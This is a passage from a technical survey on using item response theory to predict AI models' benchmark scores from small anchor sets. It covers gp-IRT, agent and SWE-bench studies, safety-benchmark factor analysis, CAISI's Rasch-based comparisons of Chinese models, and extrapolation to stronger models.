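Here v is the variance of a model's right-or-wrong answers, n is the number of anchors, and B is the typical error of the response model. In the example, v is 0.25 and n is 100. If B is 10 points, λ is 0.8 and the combined prediction is 57%, close to the true 55%. As n grows, the anchor average becomes more reliable and gets more weight. With B at 2 points, λ rises from 0.14 with 100 anchors to 0.44 with 500. For anchors chosen by clustering, Maia Polo and colleagues divide v by 4 because they assume the anchor average has half the standard deviation it would have with random anchors.

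The evaluator has to estimate B from the reference models. Maia Polo and colleagues fit the item parameters on half of those models, estimate θ for the other half from half of the items, predict their scores on the remaining items, and use the average error as the estimate. This average describes typical reference models, but a new model with an unusual profile gets the same λ. If the average error were only 2 points, λ would be 0.14 and the prediction in the example would be 64%. The mix protects against flaws that have already shown up in earlier models' results.

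This protection matters because Maia Polo and colleagues judged their response model by its predictions and published no fit statistics. Li and colleagues criticised this omission and calculated them using the published code.

### Accuracy on public benchmarks

Maia Polo and colleagues tested gp-IRT on four benchmarks: the Open LLM Leaderboard, MMLU, a light version of HELM, and AlpacaEval 2.0, in which GPT-4 compares a model's responses with those of a baseline. On the leaderboard, they fitted the item parameters to the results of three quarters of the 395 models and predicted the scores of the other quarter.

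With 100 anchors per dataset, the best methods had an average error of about 2 percentage points on every benchmark. On MMLU, only one of the 99 test models, an extremely weak one, had an error above 4 points. For a model with 60% accuracy, simply averaging its scores on random questions would take about 380 questions to reach an average error of 2 points.

Some of the four results are more impressive than others. The 100 anchors are under 1% of MMLU but about an eighth of AlpacaEval's 805 items. On the leaderboard, 30 anchors per dataset were enough, or 180 of about 29,000 items. But those anchors were used to predict the average over six datasets, where errors in opposite directions partly cancel.

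In all these tests, gp-IRT was at least as accurate as the anchor average without the response model. Later results are broadly consistent with this. In *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026) found that gp-IRT tends to have smaller errors than p-IRT or the anchor average, although they argue that the noise in its predictions harms rankings and get better results with regression. Habba and colleagues' errors of 2 to 3 points with 100 anchors per dataset are also similar to the original figure. But the gain from the response model depends on decent calibration. With only 12 reference models, Gan and colleagues found almost no gain at 50 items.

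### Repeated tests of one agent

The rows of a response matrix can be repeated benchmark runs of one AI system as it changes, rather than different AI models. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026) studies an analytics agent that answers questions about data for tens of thousands of monthly users. The agent's developers keep changing its model, prompts and tools, and rerun a benchmark of 519 tasks that takes about three hours each time. She and Lin calibrated on 287 runs from the first 28 days and predicted the pass rates of 287 runs from the next 24 days.

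To choose a fixed set of anchors, they fitted a Rasch model, sorted the tasks by difficulty, cut the list into equal slices and took the middle task of each. They also tried adaptive testing, modelling either one ability or several. The table gives the mean absolute error in percentage points.

| Tasks run | Share of benchmark | Random tasks, plain average | Fixed set, gp-IRT | Adaptive, one ability | Adaptive, several abilities |
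|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2% | 10.48 | 7.57 | 10.94 | 5.07 |
| 50 | 10% | 4.41 | 3.28 | 6.46 | 2.81 |
| 100 | 19% | 2.94 | 2.65 | 2.92 | 1.97 |
| 200 | 39% | 1.79 | 1.40 | 1.37 | 1.03 |
| 300 | 58% | 1.18 | 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| 400 | 77% | 0.69 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.29 |

Part of the improvement down each column comes from having fewer tasks left to predict. After 400 tasks, 77% of the score is already known, and an error of 0.47 points in the total corresponds to an error of about 2 points on the remaining 119 tasks. After 200 tasks, the error on the remaining tasks is 2.3 points. The fixed set's predictions for unseen tasks therefore hardly improve between those two rows, and most of the gain there comes from the smaller number of unseen tasks.

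The adaptive columns show that results can depend heavily on the response model. In simulations by Truong and colleagues, where test takers followed the Rasch model exactly, adaptive testing with that model needed 53% fewer questions on average than random testing to reach the same reliability. When She and Lin adapted the same procedure to real runs, it did worse with 50 tasks than a random sample. Allowing several abilities cut the error from 6.46 to 2.81. A likely reason is that the Rasch version picks tasks of medium difficulty regardless of the skills they need, while the version with several abilities picks tasks that measure the abilities with the most uncertain estimates.

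For the fixed set, the response model added very little. With 100 tasks, the weighted anchor average alone had an error of 2.71, compared with 2.65 for gp-IRT. We would expect this from the Rasch model because its estimate of θ makes the predicted average on the anchors equal to the observed one. If the anchors' difficulties are distributed like the benchmark's, p-IRT must give nearly the same score as the anchors.

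The mix made more difference when the anchors were less representative. With 100 anchors chosen by clustering the fitted parameters, it reduced the error from 4.21 to 2.88. But it increased the error with ten anchors chosen by clustering past results, where the weighted average was off by 6.24 points and gp-IRT by 10.11.

She and Lin then applied the fixed set, without recalibrating, to 299 runs of five other agent families with different frameworks, tools and model configurations. With 200 tasks, gp-IRT had an error of 1.47 points, close to its 1.40 for the original agent and below the 1.86 for random sampling. Across the five families combined, gp-IRT had a lower error than random sampling at 11 of the 12 set sizes, but it was sometimes worse within a single family. In one family of 34 runs, its error with 100 tasks was 3.55 points, compared with 3.32 for random sampling.

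She and Lin conclude that the calibration captures something intrinsic about task difficulty. The result supports a stable order of difficulty across these agents, but it is weaker evidence for the estimate of θ, because the weighted average without any response model transferred just as well, with an error of 1.49. The stable order may also explain why so little calibration data was enough. Item parameters from a single day's 14 runs gave an error of 1.41 with 200 tasks.

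### Agents that repair software

Even with a spending limit of $4 per task, a run on SWE-bench, a collection of 2,294 software repair tasks, can cost more than $8,000. Duan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient SWE Agent Benchmarking via Trajectory-Aware Evaluation*, try to get more out of past runs by using the record of what each agent did, its trajectory, as well as whether it passed. Their method, PTA-IRT, uses a four-parameter response model:

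P = c + (u − c)σ(a(θ − b))

The floor c allows for lucky passes, and the ceiling u allows for tasks that even a very strong agent sometimes fails. With c = 0.05 and u = 0.9, the chance of success stays between 5% and 90% for any θ. The method works in four steps.

1. A language model summarises each past trajectory: which files the agent looked at, what it edited and what path it took. A neural network turns the summary into small corrections to a and b for that agent on that task.
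2. During training, a "teacher" predicts results with these corrections and a "student" predicts them without. The training pulls the student's predictions towards the teacher's.
3. The new agent attempts only the anchor tasks. Duan and colleagues freeze all the network's weights, and with them the item parameters, so that θ is the only unknown. L-BFGS then finds the θ that best fits the agent's passes and failures.
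4. The student calculates a chance of success for every task in the benchmark, and these add up to the predicted score.

Freezing in step 3 makes this the same inference as in the five-anchor example, but with more complex item parameters. The student is necessary because the new agent has no trajectories for tasks it has not attempted.

Duan and colleagues tested the method on four versions of SWE-bench with 14 to 70 agents each, leaving out a quarter of the agents at a time. With 10% of the tasks as anchors, the error averaged 4.1 percentage points. It was 6.8 without the teacher, so the trajectories seem to help. Choosing the tasks with the most information, instead of tasks spread across difficulty levels, raised the error to 17.6.

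The seven earlier methods in the comparison had average errors of 13 to 29 points, so they are a weak standard. A model's average score on a random sample of tasks should be a much more accurate estimate. On the full SWE-bench, a 10% sample is 229 tasks, and its average would have an expected error of at most about 2.5 points, while PTA-IRT had an error of 4.8. On the three smaller versions, the sample average would typically be off by roughly 4 to 7 points, and PTA-IRT was off by 2.9 to 4.5. PTA-IRT therefore looks useful when 10% of the benchmark is a few dozen tasks, but not when it is a few hundred.

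### Score, ranking and single items

An evaluator may want to predict a model's total score, its rank among other models, or its success on a particular item. A method can predict one of these well and another badly, as four results from the two agent studies show. The rank correlations are Spearman's.

| Prediction | Average error of score | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Analytics agent, reusing stable past results | 7.4 | 0.90 |
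| Another agent family, fixed set of 100 tasks | 2.8 | 0.46 |
| Full SWE-bench, variational inference | 28.1 | 0.98 |
| Full SWE-bench, PTA-IRT | 4.8 | 0.99 |

The first row comes from a method that She and Lin call caching. It runs only the tasks whose results have varied over the past week, which were 20% of the tasks in this setting, and fills in the usual result for the others. If a task passes 75% of the time, caching counts it as a pass in every run. That distorts every run's score in much the same way, which is probably why the runs keep their order. On the full SWE-bench, variational inference produced scores that were off by 28 points, but it put only three of the 91 pairs of agents in the wrong order, one more than PTA-IRT.

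The second row shows the reverse. An error of 2.8 points is small, but it is enough to put runs with close true scores in the wrong order. Suppose two models' predictions have independent errors that average 2 points in size. If the models' true scores differ by 2 points, the predictions rank them wrongly 29% of the time. If they differ by 5 points, this falls to 8%. A rank correlation therefore depends on how widely the tested models' true scores are spread, as well as on the prediction method.

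*How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta, 2025) measures how often the better of two models on a full benchmark also does better on a small subset of it, depending on the gap between their full scores. When two models were 2 points apart on MMLU-Pro, no method of choosing ten items ranked them correctly more than 65% of the time. With 500 items, several methods, including random choice, passed 90%. Yauney and colleagues call a comparison reliable if the order is right at least 80% of the time. Comparing similar models reliably often took 250 items. With 25 items from MMLU-Pro, more than half of the comparisons among instruction-tuned models with 8 billion parameters were unreliable.

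When all the models answer the same anchors, a Rasch model cannot improve on ranking them by number correct, because its ability estimate, θ, then depends only on that number. On Civil Comments, a dataset for detecting toxic comments, Truong and colleagues found a correlation of 0.99 between θ and the average score, and the two rankings were identical. An item response model can change the order only if it gives items different weights or if the models answered different items.

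Success on a single item is harder to predict than a score or a rank. In the five-item table, the best guess is that the new model solves the first three items and fails the last two. Even if θ and all the difficulties are exactly right, we should expect a quarter of such guesses to be wrong. With 1,000 unseen items of these five difficulties, the same probabilities would predict the model's average to within about 1.3 points, because lucky and unlucky results cancel. A method that predicts 60% for every item can even get the total score exactly right without distinguishing between items.

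Truong and colleagues tested this third kind of prediction with two separate sets of 50 items. The Rasch model had an AUC of 0.78, compared with the AUC from using a single average for all items, which is always 0.5.

The AUC of 0.78 does not depend on the estimated ability, so the 50 anchor answers contribute nothing to it. When we calculate the AUC for one language model at a time, only the order of its predictions matters, and in the Rasch model θ does not affect that order. If we had wrongly estimated θ = −2 in the running example, the five predictions would have been 38%, 18%, 8%, 3% and 1%, which are far too low but in the same order, so the AUC would have been the same. The experiment therefore shows that difficulties fitted to other language models put the items in a useful order for a new one.

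In other comparisons, Truong and colleagues also found that much of the power to predict individual answers comes from the items' difficulties and not from the models' abilities. To isolate the contribution of ability, θ, we would have to check, for each item, whether the models that solved it had higher predicted chances than those that failed. *Pinocchio* (2026), which presents a method for predicting whether a language model's answer is correct, includes a check of this kind. Within a single question, its predictions had an AUC of 0.73, compared with 0.5 for a predictor that ignored the answer.

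## Predicting performance on other tasks

An evaluator may want to predict a new model's score on a benchmark the model has not attempted. The calculation is the same as for the unseen items of a single benchmark, but it now depends on the third of the five assumptions, which is that the new model's success on the target items depends on the same ability as its success on the anchors, and that the target items' parameters are on the anchors' scale. Reference models that attempted both sets of items can provide the common scale, but they cannot guarantee that the new model's success on both sets depends on the same ability.

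### A mathematics specialist on a law benchmark

Suppose a developer trains an AI model heavily on mathematics, and it solves 88% of mathematics items and 50% of law items. Because all of these are Rasch items with difficulty 0 on the same scale, its ability is 2 in mathematics and 0 in law. The evaluator gives the model only mathematics anchors, but enough of them to make the error in θ negligible.

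A response model with one general ability puts the specialist at θ = 2 and predicts 88% on law, which is 38 points too high.

A response model with separate abilities for mathematics and law has to infer the legal ability from a prior. With the prior used earlier, in which two abilities have a correlation of 0.8, the expected legal ability is 1.6, with a standard deviation of 0.6. The predicted law score is 83%, with a 95% interval of 60% to 94%, which still excludes the true score of 50%. Judging by the reference models, only about one in 260 models with this mathematical ability would be so weak at law, but the developer deliberately built this model that way.

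The third option splits ability into a general part, g, and a part specific to each subject, s:

P = σ(g + s − b)

If g accounts for 80% of the variance in every subject, any two subjects again have a correlation of 0.8. The specialist's mathematical ability of 2 then consists of 1.6 from g and 0.4 specific to mathematics, so its expected legal ability is 1.6 and the prediction is again 83%.

Using more varied anchors helps much more than using a richer response model. Suppose equal numbers of anchors come from mathematics, history, biology and programming, and the specialist in mathematics has ability 0 in the other three.

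| Anchors | Law, one ability | Law, general plus specific | New mathematics items, one ability | New mathematics items, general plus specific |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics only | 88% | 83% | 88% | 88% |
| Four subjects | 60% | 62% | 60% | 88% |
| True score | 50% | 50% | 88% | 88% |

With four subjects, both response models come within 12 points on law. The single-ability model now underestimates the specialist in mathematics, because it averages the specialist's strength there with its weaknesses elsewhere.

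Anchors from the target subject correct the prediction directly. In the version with two abilities, adding ten law anchors, five of which the specialist solves, lowers the law prediction from 83% to 70%. With 50 law anchors, of which it solves half, the prediction falls to 57%.

### Predicting 112 tasks from 16 items

How much this matters depends on how strongly real abilities correlate. Krumdick and colleagues measured this by running 65 language models on 109,564 items from 163 tasks, using the same software throughout, so that every model answered every item. In a factor analysis of the results, a single factor explained almost 70% of the variance, and two more were distinguishable from random noise.

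Their response model resembles the general-plus-specific form, except that the extra abilities belong to no particular task:

P = σ(a(g + k₁θ₁ + k₂θ₂ − b))

Every item depends on g, and the weights k₁ and k₂ set how much it also depends on the other two abilities. During calibration, the loss includes a second cross-entropy term for predicting the answers from g alone. This keeps the fit close to a single ability unless the data clearly support more than one.

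In each of 20 random splits, Krumdick and colleagues set aside ten models and calibrated all the items on the other 55. The ten models then each answered a few items from 16 tasks, and the fitted response model used those answers to predict each held-out model's accuracy on 112 other tasks. These 112 tasks were new to the ten models, but their items had already been calibrated on the other 55.

The mean absolute error was below 7 percentage points with 16 adaptively chosen items and below 6 with 128. Part of this error is unavoidable because Krumdick and colleagues scored each prediction against 128 items of the target task. In a sample of this size, the measured accuracy of a model with a true accuracy of 70% will differ from 70% by about 3 points on average.

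They also tested predictions within a single task, where anchors and targets come from the same source. The error there was 5.5 points with 16 items and 3.4 with 128. With 16 items, predictions for other tasks were only slightly less accurate than this, because most of the error came from having so few answers. With 128 items, predictions for the same task were nearly as good as the target samples allow, while predictions for other tasks had improved by only about a point. Most of the remaining error for other tasks was probably due to differences between tasks, which more anchors do not remove.

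Some of the held-out tasks were similar to the tasks used to make the predictions. Of the 163 tasks, 57 are subjects of MMLU and seven are topics of MATH, a set of competition problems. The researchers divided the tasks at random, so a model's answers on high school biology could be used to predict its performance on college biology. Nearly all the tasks also consist of short questions with clear answers, and Krumdick and colleagues caution that long tasks with many steps may require other abilities.

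Spreading the same number of anchors over more tasks improved the predictions, as in the law example. Choosing the anchors well also helped. An item that is informative about θ may be of little use for predicting the target tasks, so the adaptive version picked the items that would most reduce the uncertainty of the predicted answers on those tasks. Another version divided this reduction by the number of tokens, the units of text that a language model reads and writes, that the item was expected to use. This lowered the number of tokens needed to reach an error of 7 points from 141,000 to 22,000. Picking items only because they used the fewest tokens worked badly.

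The hardest of the 65 models to predict was Qwen2-Math-7B-Instruct, a mathematics specialist. With 16 items, allowing several abilities instead of one reduced its error considerably. This may be partly because the reference models often included a related model. The 72-billion-parameter version of the same specialist was among them in about 86% of the splits where the smaller one was not. A new kind of specialist would have no related model to include. With 128 items, predictions for Microsoft's phi-4 were much better with a single ability than with several.

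With 1,024 fixed anchors, a plain regression beat the response model. The regression learns a separate formula for each target task, from the reference models' anchor answers to their scores on that task. With so many anchor answers, the evaluator no longer needs a shared ability to connect the tasks.

### Tasks that no model has attempted

All these predictions used target items that reference models had already answered. When a benchmark is new, nobody knows how difficult its items are, so even a perfect estimate of θ gives no prediction. *Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues, 2026) estimates the difficulties from the tasks themselves. It studies coding agents on four benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified; the harder SWE-bench Pro; Terminal-Bench 2.0, where agents work in a command-line terminal; and GSO, where they have to make programs run nearly as fast as an expert's version.

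An agent consists of a language model and a scaffold, and Ge and colleagues give each its own ability:

P = σ(θ_model + θ_scaffold − b)

A language model with an ability of 1.0, in a scaffold that adds 0.5, has a 62% chance of solving a task of difficulty 1. Estimating the model and scaffold separately also helps put different benchmarks on one scale, because public leaderboards rarely include the same agent but often include the same language model in different scaffolds.

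To estimate difficulty, another language model rates every task on 15 features, such as how much specialised knowledge it requires. The model bases its ratings on the problem statement, the surrounding code, the tests and the reference solution. A regression then relates the ratings to the difficulties of tasks that agents have already attempted. As an alternative, Ge and colleagues used embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model uses to represent text.

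The strictest test was to fit everything on three benchmarks and predict the results on the fourth. The table compares the AUC in this test with the AUC in easier settings. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Prediction | SWE-bench Pro | GSO |
|---|---|---|
| New benchmark, from the language model's average success rate | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| New benchmark, difficulties from ratings | 0.70 | 0.74 |
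| New tasks of a known benchmark, difficulties from ratings | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Difficulties fitted to all the answers | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Moving from a known benchmark to a new one lowers the AUC by only 0.04 or 0.05. Using rated difficulties instead of fitted ones lowers it by about 0.2, although the last row is too favourable because that fit included the answers it predicted. Ability therefore seems to carry over between these coding benchmarks better than task descriptions predict difficulty. Fitting one set of abilities to all four benchmarks also gave almost the same AUC on SWE-bench Pro as fitting that benchmark alone (0.913 against 0.918), but this is weak evidence because item difficulties account for much of any AUC.

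The AUC also leaves half of the third assumption untested, because it would not change if the regression placed every GSO task one unit too low. Before relying on a predicted score for a new benchmark, an evaluator would need to run a few agents on the benchmark to check whether the predicted difficulties are too high or too low overall. Ge and colleagues recommend treating these difficulties as a first estimate.

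Splitting an agent's ability into a language model part and a scaffold part works well when both parts are known. For new pairings of familiar language models and scaffolds, the AUC was 0.93 on SWE-bench Verified. The sum of the two abilities was also a useful starting point for adaptive testing. Before the new agent had attempted any tasks, this sum was as accurate as an estimate from about ten random tasks. The method cannot handle a new language model or scaffold, and it may fail when developers train a model for one particular scaffold, because the two abilities then no longer add up.

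Another approach replaces the anchors with a scaling law, a formula that relates ability to the computation used in training. Truong and colleagues estimated ability (θ) this way. Ge and colleagues point out that the amount of training computation is unavailable for many language models, especially proprietary ones.

### Whole benchmarks as anchors

Developers seldom publish answers to individual items, but a new release often comes with dozens of benchmark scores. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, treat each benchmark as if it were one large item. They collected 2,604 public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, which fill 23% of the table. Their method, BenchPress, fills in the rest:

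1. Convert each percentage score s into log-odds, log(s / (100 − s)).
2. Rescale every benchmark to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
3. Describe each cell as a general level, plus an offset for the model, an offset for the benchmark and a correction. The correction multiplies two numbers for the model by two numbers for the benchmark and adds the products. Choose all these numbers to fit the known scores.
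4. Convert the result back into a percentage.

Without the correction, this is close to a Rasch model for whole benchmarks, with the AI model's offset as its ability. The correction allows for the AI model's strengths and weaknesses.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos chose two factors because that number gave the lowest error on hidden scores. In the completed table, the first factor orders models by general capability, and the second separates long-context and coding benchmarks from web search and competition mathematics. They also report that two factors explain over 90% of the variance in parts of the table without gaps. This is less impressive than it sounds because the part with the most benchmarks, 13, covers only six models, and five factors would explain all the variance among six models.

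When the researchers hid half of each model's scores, the median error was 4.6 points. In a more realistic test, they predicted the scores of 27 models using only models released earlier. The median error was 9.2 points with one known score, 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten. The last figure understates the error on hidden scores because the known scores count as errors of zero. For a model with 30 scores, ten of them known, the median of all 30 errors is about the 25th percentile of the errors on the 20 hidden scores.

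A search for the five most useful benchmarks selected GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science), Humanity's Last Exam, Codeforces (competitive programming), MMLU-Pro and ARC-AGI-1 (abstract puzzles). Together they gave a median error of 3.9 points. The search and the test used the same table, so the error would probably be somewhat higher on future models. These medians can't be compared with the mean error of 7 points from Krumdick and colleagues, because the size of the worst misses doesn't affect a median.

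Some of the error comes from the scores themselves. A model's score on the same benchmark can change by more than 5 points depending on the testing software, and most of the scores come from the models' own developers. Results on individual items can also depend on the software. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared its own grading with HELM's, item by item, and found close agreement on GSM8K but substantial disagreement on other benchmarks.

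Zeng and Papailiopoulos then examined which benchmarks are hard to predict, and three properties mattered:

- The models' scores are widely spread, which leaves more room for error.
- Few models have a score on the benchmark.
- No other benchmark has a correlation of at least 0.85 with it.

Removing every other benchmark in the same category, such as all the other mathematics benchmarks, did not noticeably increase the error. The test covered 43 benchmarks in a table where most scores rise and fall together. It shows that a strongly correlated benchmark is useful whatever its subject, but not that mathematics predicts law. An evaluator choosing anchors should therefore check how strongly benchmarks correlate across the reference models before relying on subject names.

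Predictions were also better when the table contained another model with a very similar profile, and the typical error varied about fortyfold between models. Zeng and Papailiopoulos warn that BenchPress is unreliable for a model without such a match, and the mathematics specialist has none. They also trained a second program to estimate how far off each prediction was likely to be. Among the 20% of predictions with the lowest estimated error, the median actual error was 1.8 points.

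A language model can also predict missing scores. The researchers gave GPT-5.5 the scores of five similar models and asked it to estimate the missing score. With the names hidden, its median error was 4.7 points, about the same as BenchPress's. With the names visible, the error was 3.5 points, perhaps because GPT-5.5 had memorized published results.

### Safety benchmarks and opposing traits

A model that does well on one capability benchmark usually does well on the others, but this pattern does not hold for safety benchmarks. Spagliardi and colleagues noted that safety benchmarks cover different kinds of harm rather than one underlying competence. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks with 5,255 items. They fitted a separate two-parameter model to each benchmark, which gave every language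 model eight ability estimates. They then looked for common factors behind these estimates, using the 134 language models with complete results.

One factor explained 47% of the variance, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. The researchers named the three by looking at the benchmarks in each group:

- Refusal strictness covers HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and AHB, which reward a model for refusing harmful requests. OR-Bench-Hard belongs to the same factor with the opposite sign, because it rewards answering harmless requests that merely look dangerous.
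- Truthfulness covers TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer.
- Contextual harm covers AdvBench and Health-ORSC.

Abilities on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlate at 0.89, and their correlations with ability on OR-Bench-Hard lie between −0.67 and −0.77. If an evaluator uses HarmBench items as anchors and a new model's ability comes out one standard deviation above average, the best prediction for OR-Bench-Hard, at a correlation of −0.7, is 0.7 standard deviations below average. A response model with a single "safety" ability and positive discriminations throughout would predict an above-average result.

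Giving the OR-Bench-Hard items negative discriminations would correct the sign, but it would not help predict truthfulness, whose correlation with refusal strictness is 0.01. Refusal anchors give no information about truthfulness, so the best prediction is the reference models' average, with their full spread as the uncertainty.

A small set of anchors for each factor solves the problem. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues built three 25-item tests, one per factor, which together use under 2% of the suite, and tried them on language models left out of the calibration. The rank correlations with the full results were 0.94 for refusal strictness, 0.83 for truthfulness and 0.89 for contextual harm. Random sets of the same size reached 0.90, 0.67 and 0.87, so careful selection made a large difference only for truthfulness. Dedicated anchors also mattered for truthfulness. When the researchers spread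 25 items over all eight benchmarks, the rank correlation for TruthfulQA fell from 0.73 to 0.60.

The number of factors is less certain than the conflict between refusing and over-refusing. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say that they cannot cleanly distinguish between two and three factors with their data, and that the factor names only summarise which benchmarks go together. They add that a short test can reproduce a benchmark without showing that the benchmark predicts safety in deployment.

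### One capability number for many benchmarks

Despite these differences, several organisations summarise a model's capabilities in a single number. The best-known example is the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI. The index places around 40 whole benchmarks on one scale, using a statistical model broadly similar to item response theory, according to a summary of *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers describe AI capabilities, says the index uses each model's best score on a benchmark across settings such as thinking effort.

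Assigning Claude 3.5 Sonnet a value of 130 and GPT-5 a value of 150 sets the scale's zero and unit. If their fitted abilities (θ) were 0.5 and 2.5, each unit of θ would equal 10 points, and a model with θ = 1.5 would score 140.

*Frontier Lag* found a correlation of 0.93 between the index and the Arena rating, which comes from people's votes on pairs of chatbot answers. Even at that correlation, predicting one from the other has a typical error of about a third of a standard deviation, which can be enough to change the order of the top models. Zeng and Papailiopoulos also cite an analysis by Greg Burnham of Epoch AI that divides the scores behind the index into general capability and a second systematic component that depends on the provider.

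### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) used a single measure of ability to judge how far DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, was behind the leading American models. It fitted a Rasch model to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, giving equal weight to five domains: cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

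CAISI reports ability in points, where 200 points multiply the odds of solving a task by about three. One unit of θ equals about 174 points. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 points and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point gap multiplies the odds by 14, so on a task where DeepSeek V4 Pro has a 50% chance, GPT-5.5 should succeed 93% of the time.

The comparison with Claude Opus 4.6 shows what the single number leaves out.

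| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cybersecurity) | 32% | 46% |
| PortBench (translating programs) | 44% | 60% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | 46% | 63% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 74% | 79% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 90% | 91% |
| FrontierScience (science) | 74% | 72% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 97% | 92% |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96% | 95% |
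| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 96% | 94% |
| Fitted ability in points | 800 | 999 |

The Rasch model predicts that Opus 4.6 will lead on every benchmark, but DeepSeek V4 Pro led on four of the nine, including all three in mathematics. These leads are small and may be chance. Both models also solve nearly all the mathematics problems, so those results provide little information about θ and are only weak evidence against a single ability. They would still have been misleading as anchors. An evaluator with only the mathematics results would have rated DeepSeek V4 Pro at least as highly as Opus 4.6 and predicted similar scores on cybersecurity, where DeepSeek V4 Pro was 14 points behind.

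The headline result shows a similar difference. On the benchmarks in DeepSeek's report, the model was about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which had come out two months earlier. On CAISI's suite, it was about level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI had committed to its suite in advance, and it reproduced DeepSeek's result on GPQA Diamond to rule out errors in its setup. The difference could arise because the two suites test different abilities, because DeepSeek selected favourable benchmarks, or because its model saw some of the public questions in training, and CAISI's comparison cannot separate these explanations.

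The reported margin of error does not account for the choice of benchmarks. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, the margin is 28 points either way, but the gap between it and Opus 4.6, its equal on DeepSeek's benchmarks, is 199 points. Running more tasks from the same 16 benchmarks would reduce the margin without changing the 199-point gap.

The table's score of 32% for DeepSeek V4 Pro on CTF-Archive-Diamond is partly a prediction. CAISI ran the model on only some of the 285 challenges and used the response model to fill in the rest. It did not publish the size of this subset or a margin of error for the score, or say whether it estimated θ from cybersecurity tasks alone. If it also used results from mathematics and science, the cybersecurity score would partly reflect the assumption that a single ability underlies performance in all these fields.

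In May 2026, CAISI promised a more detailed account of the method. Its July report, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), has a one-page appendix with the Rasch formula and the rules for drawing trend lines, but no item difficulties or tests of fit. CAISI's later evaluation of Kimi K3, another Chinese model, refers readers to the earlier reports.

The July assessment made one change, which was to fit cybersecurity separately from overall capability. The UK AI Security Institute also reports a separate lag for cybersecurity, according to the newsletter Import AI (2026). Epoch AI does too, and Barry describes its cyber index in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The table shows how many months earlier a leading closed model had reached the same level.

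| Evaluator | Tasks | Model | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Five domains | DeepSeek V4 Pro | about 8 |
| CAISI | Overall | GLM-5.2 | about 6 |
| CAISI | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.2 | about 4 |
| UK AI Security Institute | Narrow cybersecurity tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4.3 |
| Epoch AI | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |

Predicting GLM-5.2's cybersecurity results from its overall ability would have made the model look about two months further behind than it was. Cybersecurity itself may involve more than one ability, since the UK institute found a somewhat longer lag on its cyber ranges (simulated networks where an attack takes many steps) than on narrow tasks.

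## New models stronger than the reference models

The fourth assumption is that the new model's ability lies within the range the scale covers. If the reference models' abilities run from −2 to 2, predicting results for a model with θ = 1 is interpolation, while a model with θ = 3 requires extrapolation. A model weaker than every reference model also requires extrapolation, but evaluators seldom need that case.

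Predicting a new frontier model's capabilities usually requires extrapolating beyond the reference models. Developers release frontier models because they outperform earlier models, and only earlier models can serve as references. The Open LLM Leaderboard, which supplies much of the published item-level data, also leaves out the leading closed models. A developer that calibrates on checkpoints from its own training runs has the same problem, because later checkpoints should be stronger.

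### Items that are too hard or too easy

Suppose four reference models with θ = −1, 0, 1 and 2 all fail a Rasch item. The chance of this is 60% if the item's difficulty b is 3, and 97% if b is 6. The likelihood keeps rising with b, so without a prior the difficulty has no finite estimate, just like the ability of a model with a perfect score.

The reference models will probably fail an item whether its difficulty is b = 3 or b = 6, so their results do not determine which value is right. A new model with ability θ = 4 has a 73% chance of success if b = 3 and a 12% chance if b = 6. If such items make up a fifth of a benchmark, the new model's predicted score could differ by 12 points depending on which value is used.

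Saturated anchors, which nearly every strong model solves, provide little information about a new strong model's ability. A Rasch item that the new model has a 99% chance of solving carries information of 0.99 × 0.01, or 0.0099. That is about one twenty-fifth of the 0.25 it would carry at 50%, so 100 such anchors locate the model about as precisely as four whose difficulty matches its ability.

A model that solves 99 of 100 anchors of difficulty 0 has an estimated ability of 4.6, with a standard error of 1.0. Its predicted success rate on other items of difficulty 0 is 99%, with a 95% interval of 93% to 99.9%. On items of difficulty 5, the predicted rate is 40%, with an interval of 9% to 83%. Saturated anchors can therefore still predict a model's score on the rest of an easy benchmark, but not on a harder one.

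### Eleven methods on nineteen benchmarks

*How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compares 11 ways of predicting a model's score from at most 50 items. It uses 19 benchmarks, each with between 277 and 50,000 items and results from between 83 and 448 models. Eighteen test language understanding, knowledge or reasoning, and the other, ImageNet, tests image classification.

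They ran two experiments, each with 100 random trials. For interpolation, they drew three quarters of the models at random as references and predicted the rest. For extrapolation, they ranked the models by their full score, used the bottom half as references and predicted the top 30%. The table gives the mean absolute error with 50 items, in percentage points.

| Method | Similar models | Stronger models |
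|---|---|---|
| Plain average of a random sample | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Regression on a random sample | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| The same, best of 10,000 samples | 2.7 | 12.8 |
| Lasso, a regression that keeps only 50 items | 3.6 | 16.6 |
| Items and regression weights optimised together | 3.0 | 8.2 |
| Principal components | 3.7 | 14.9 |
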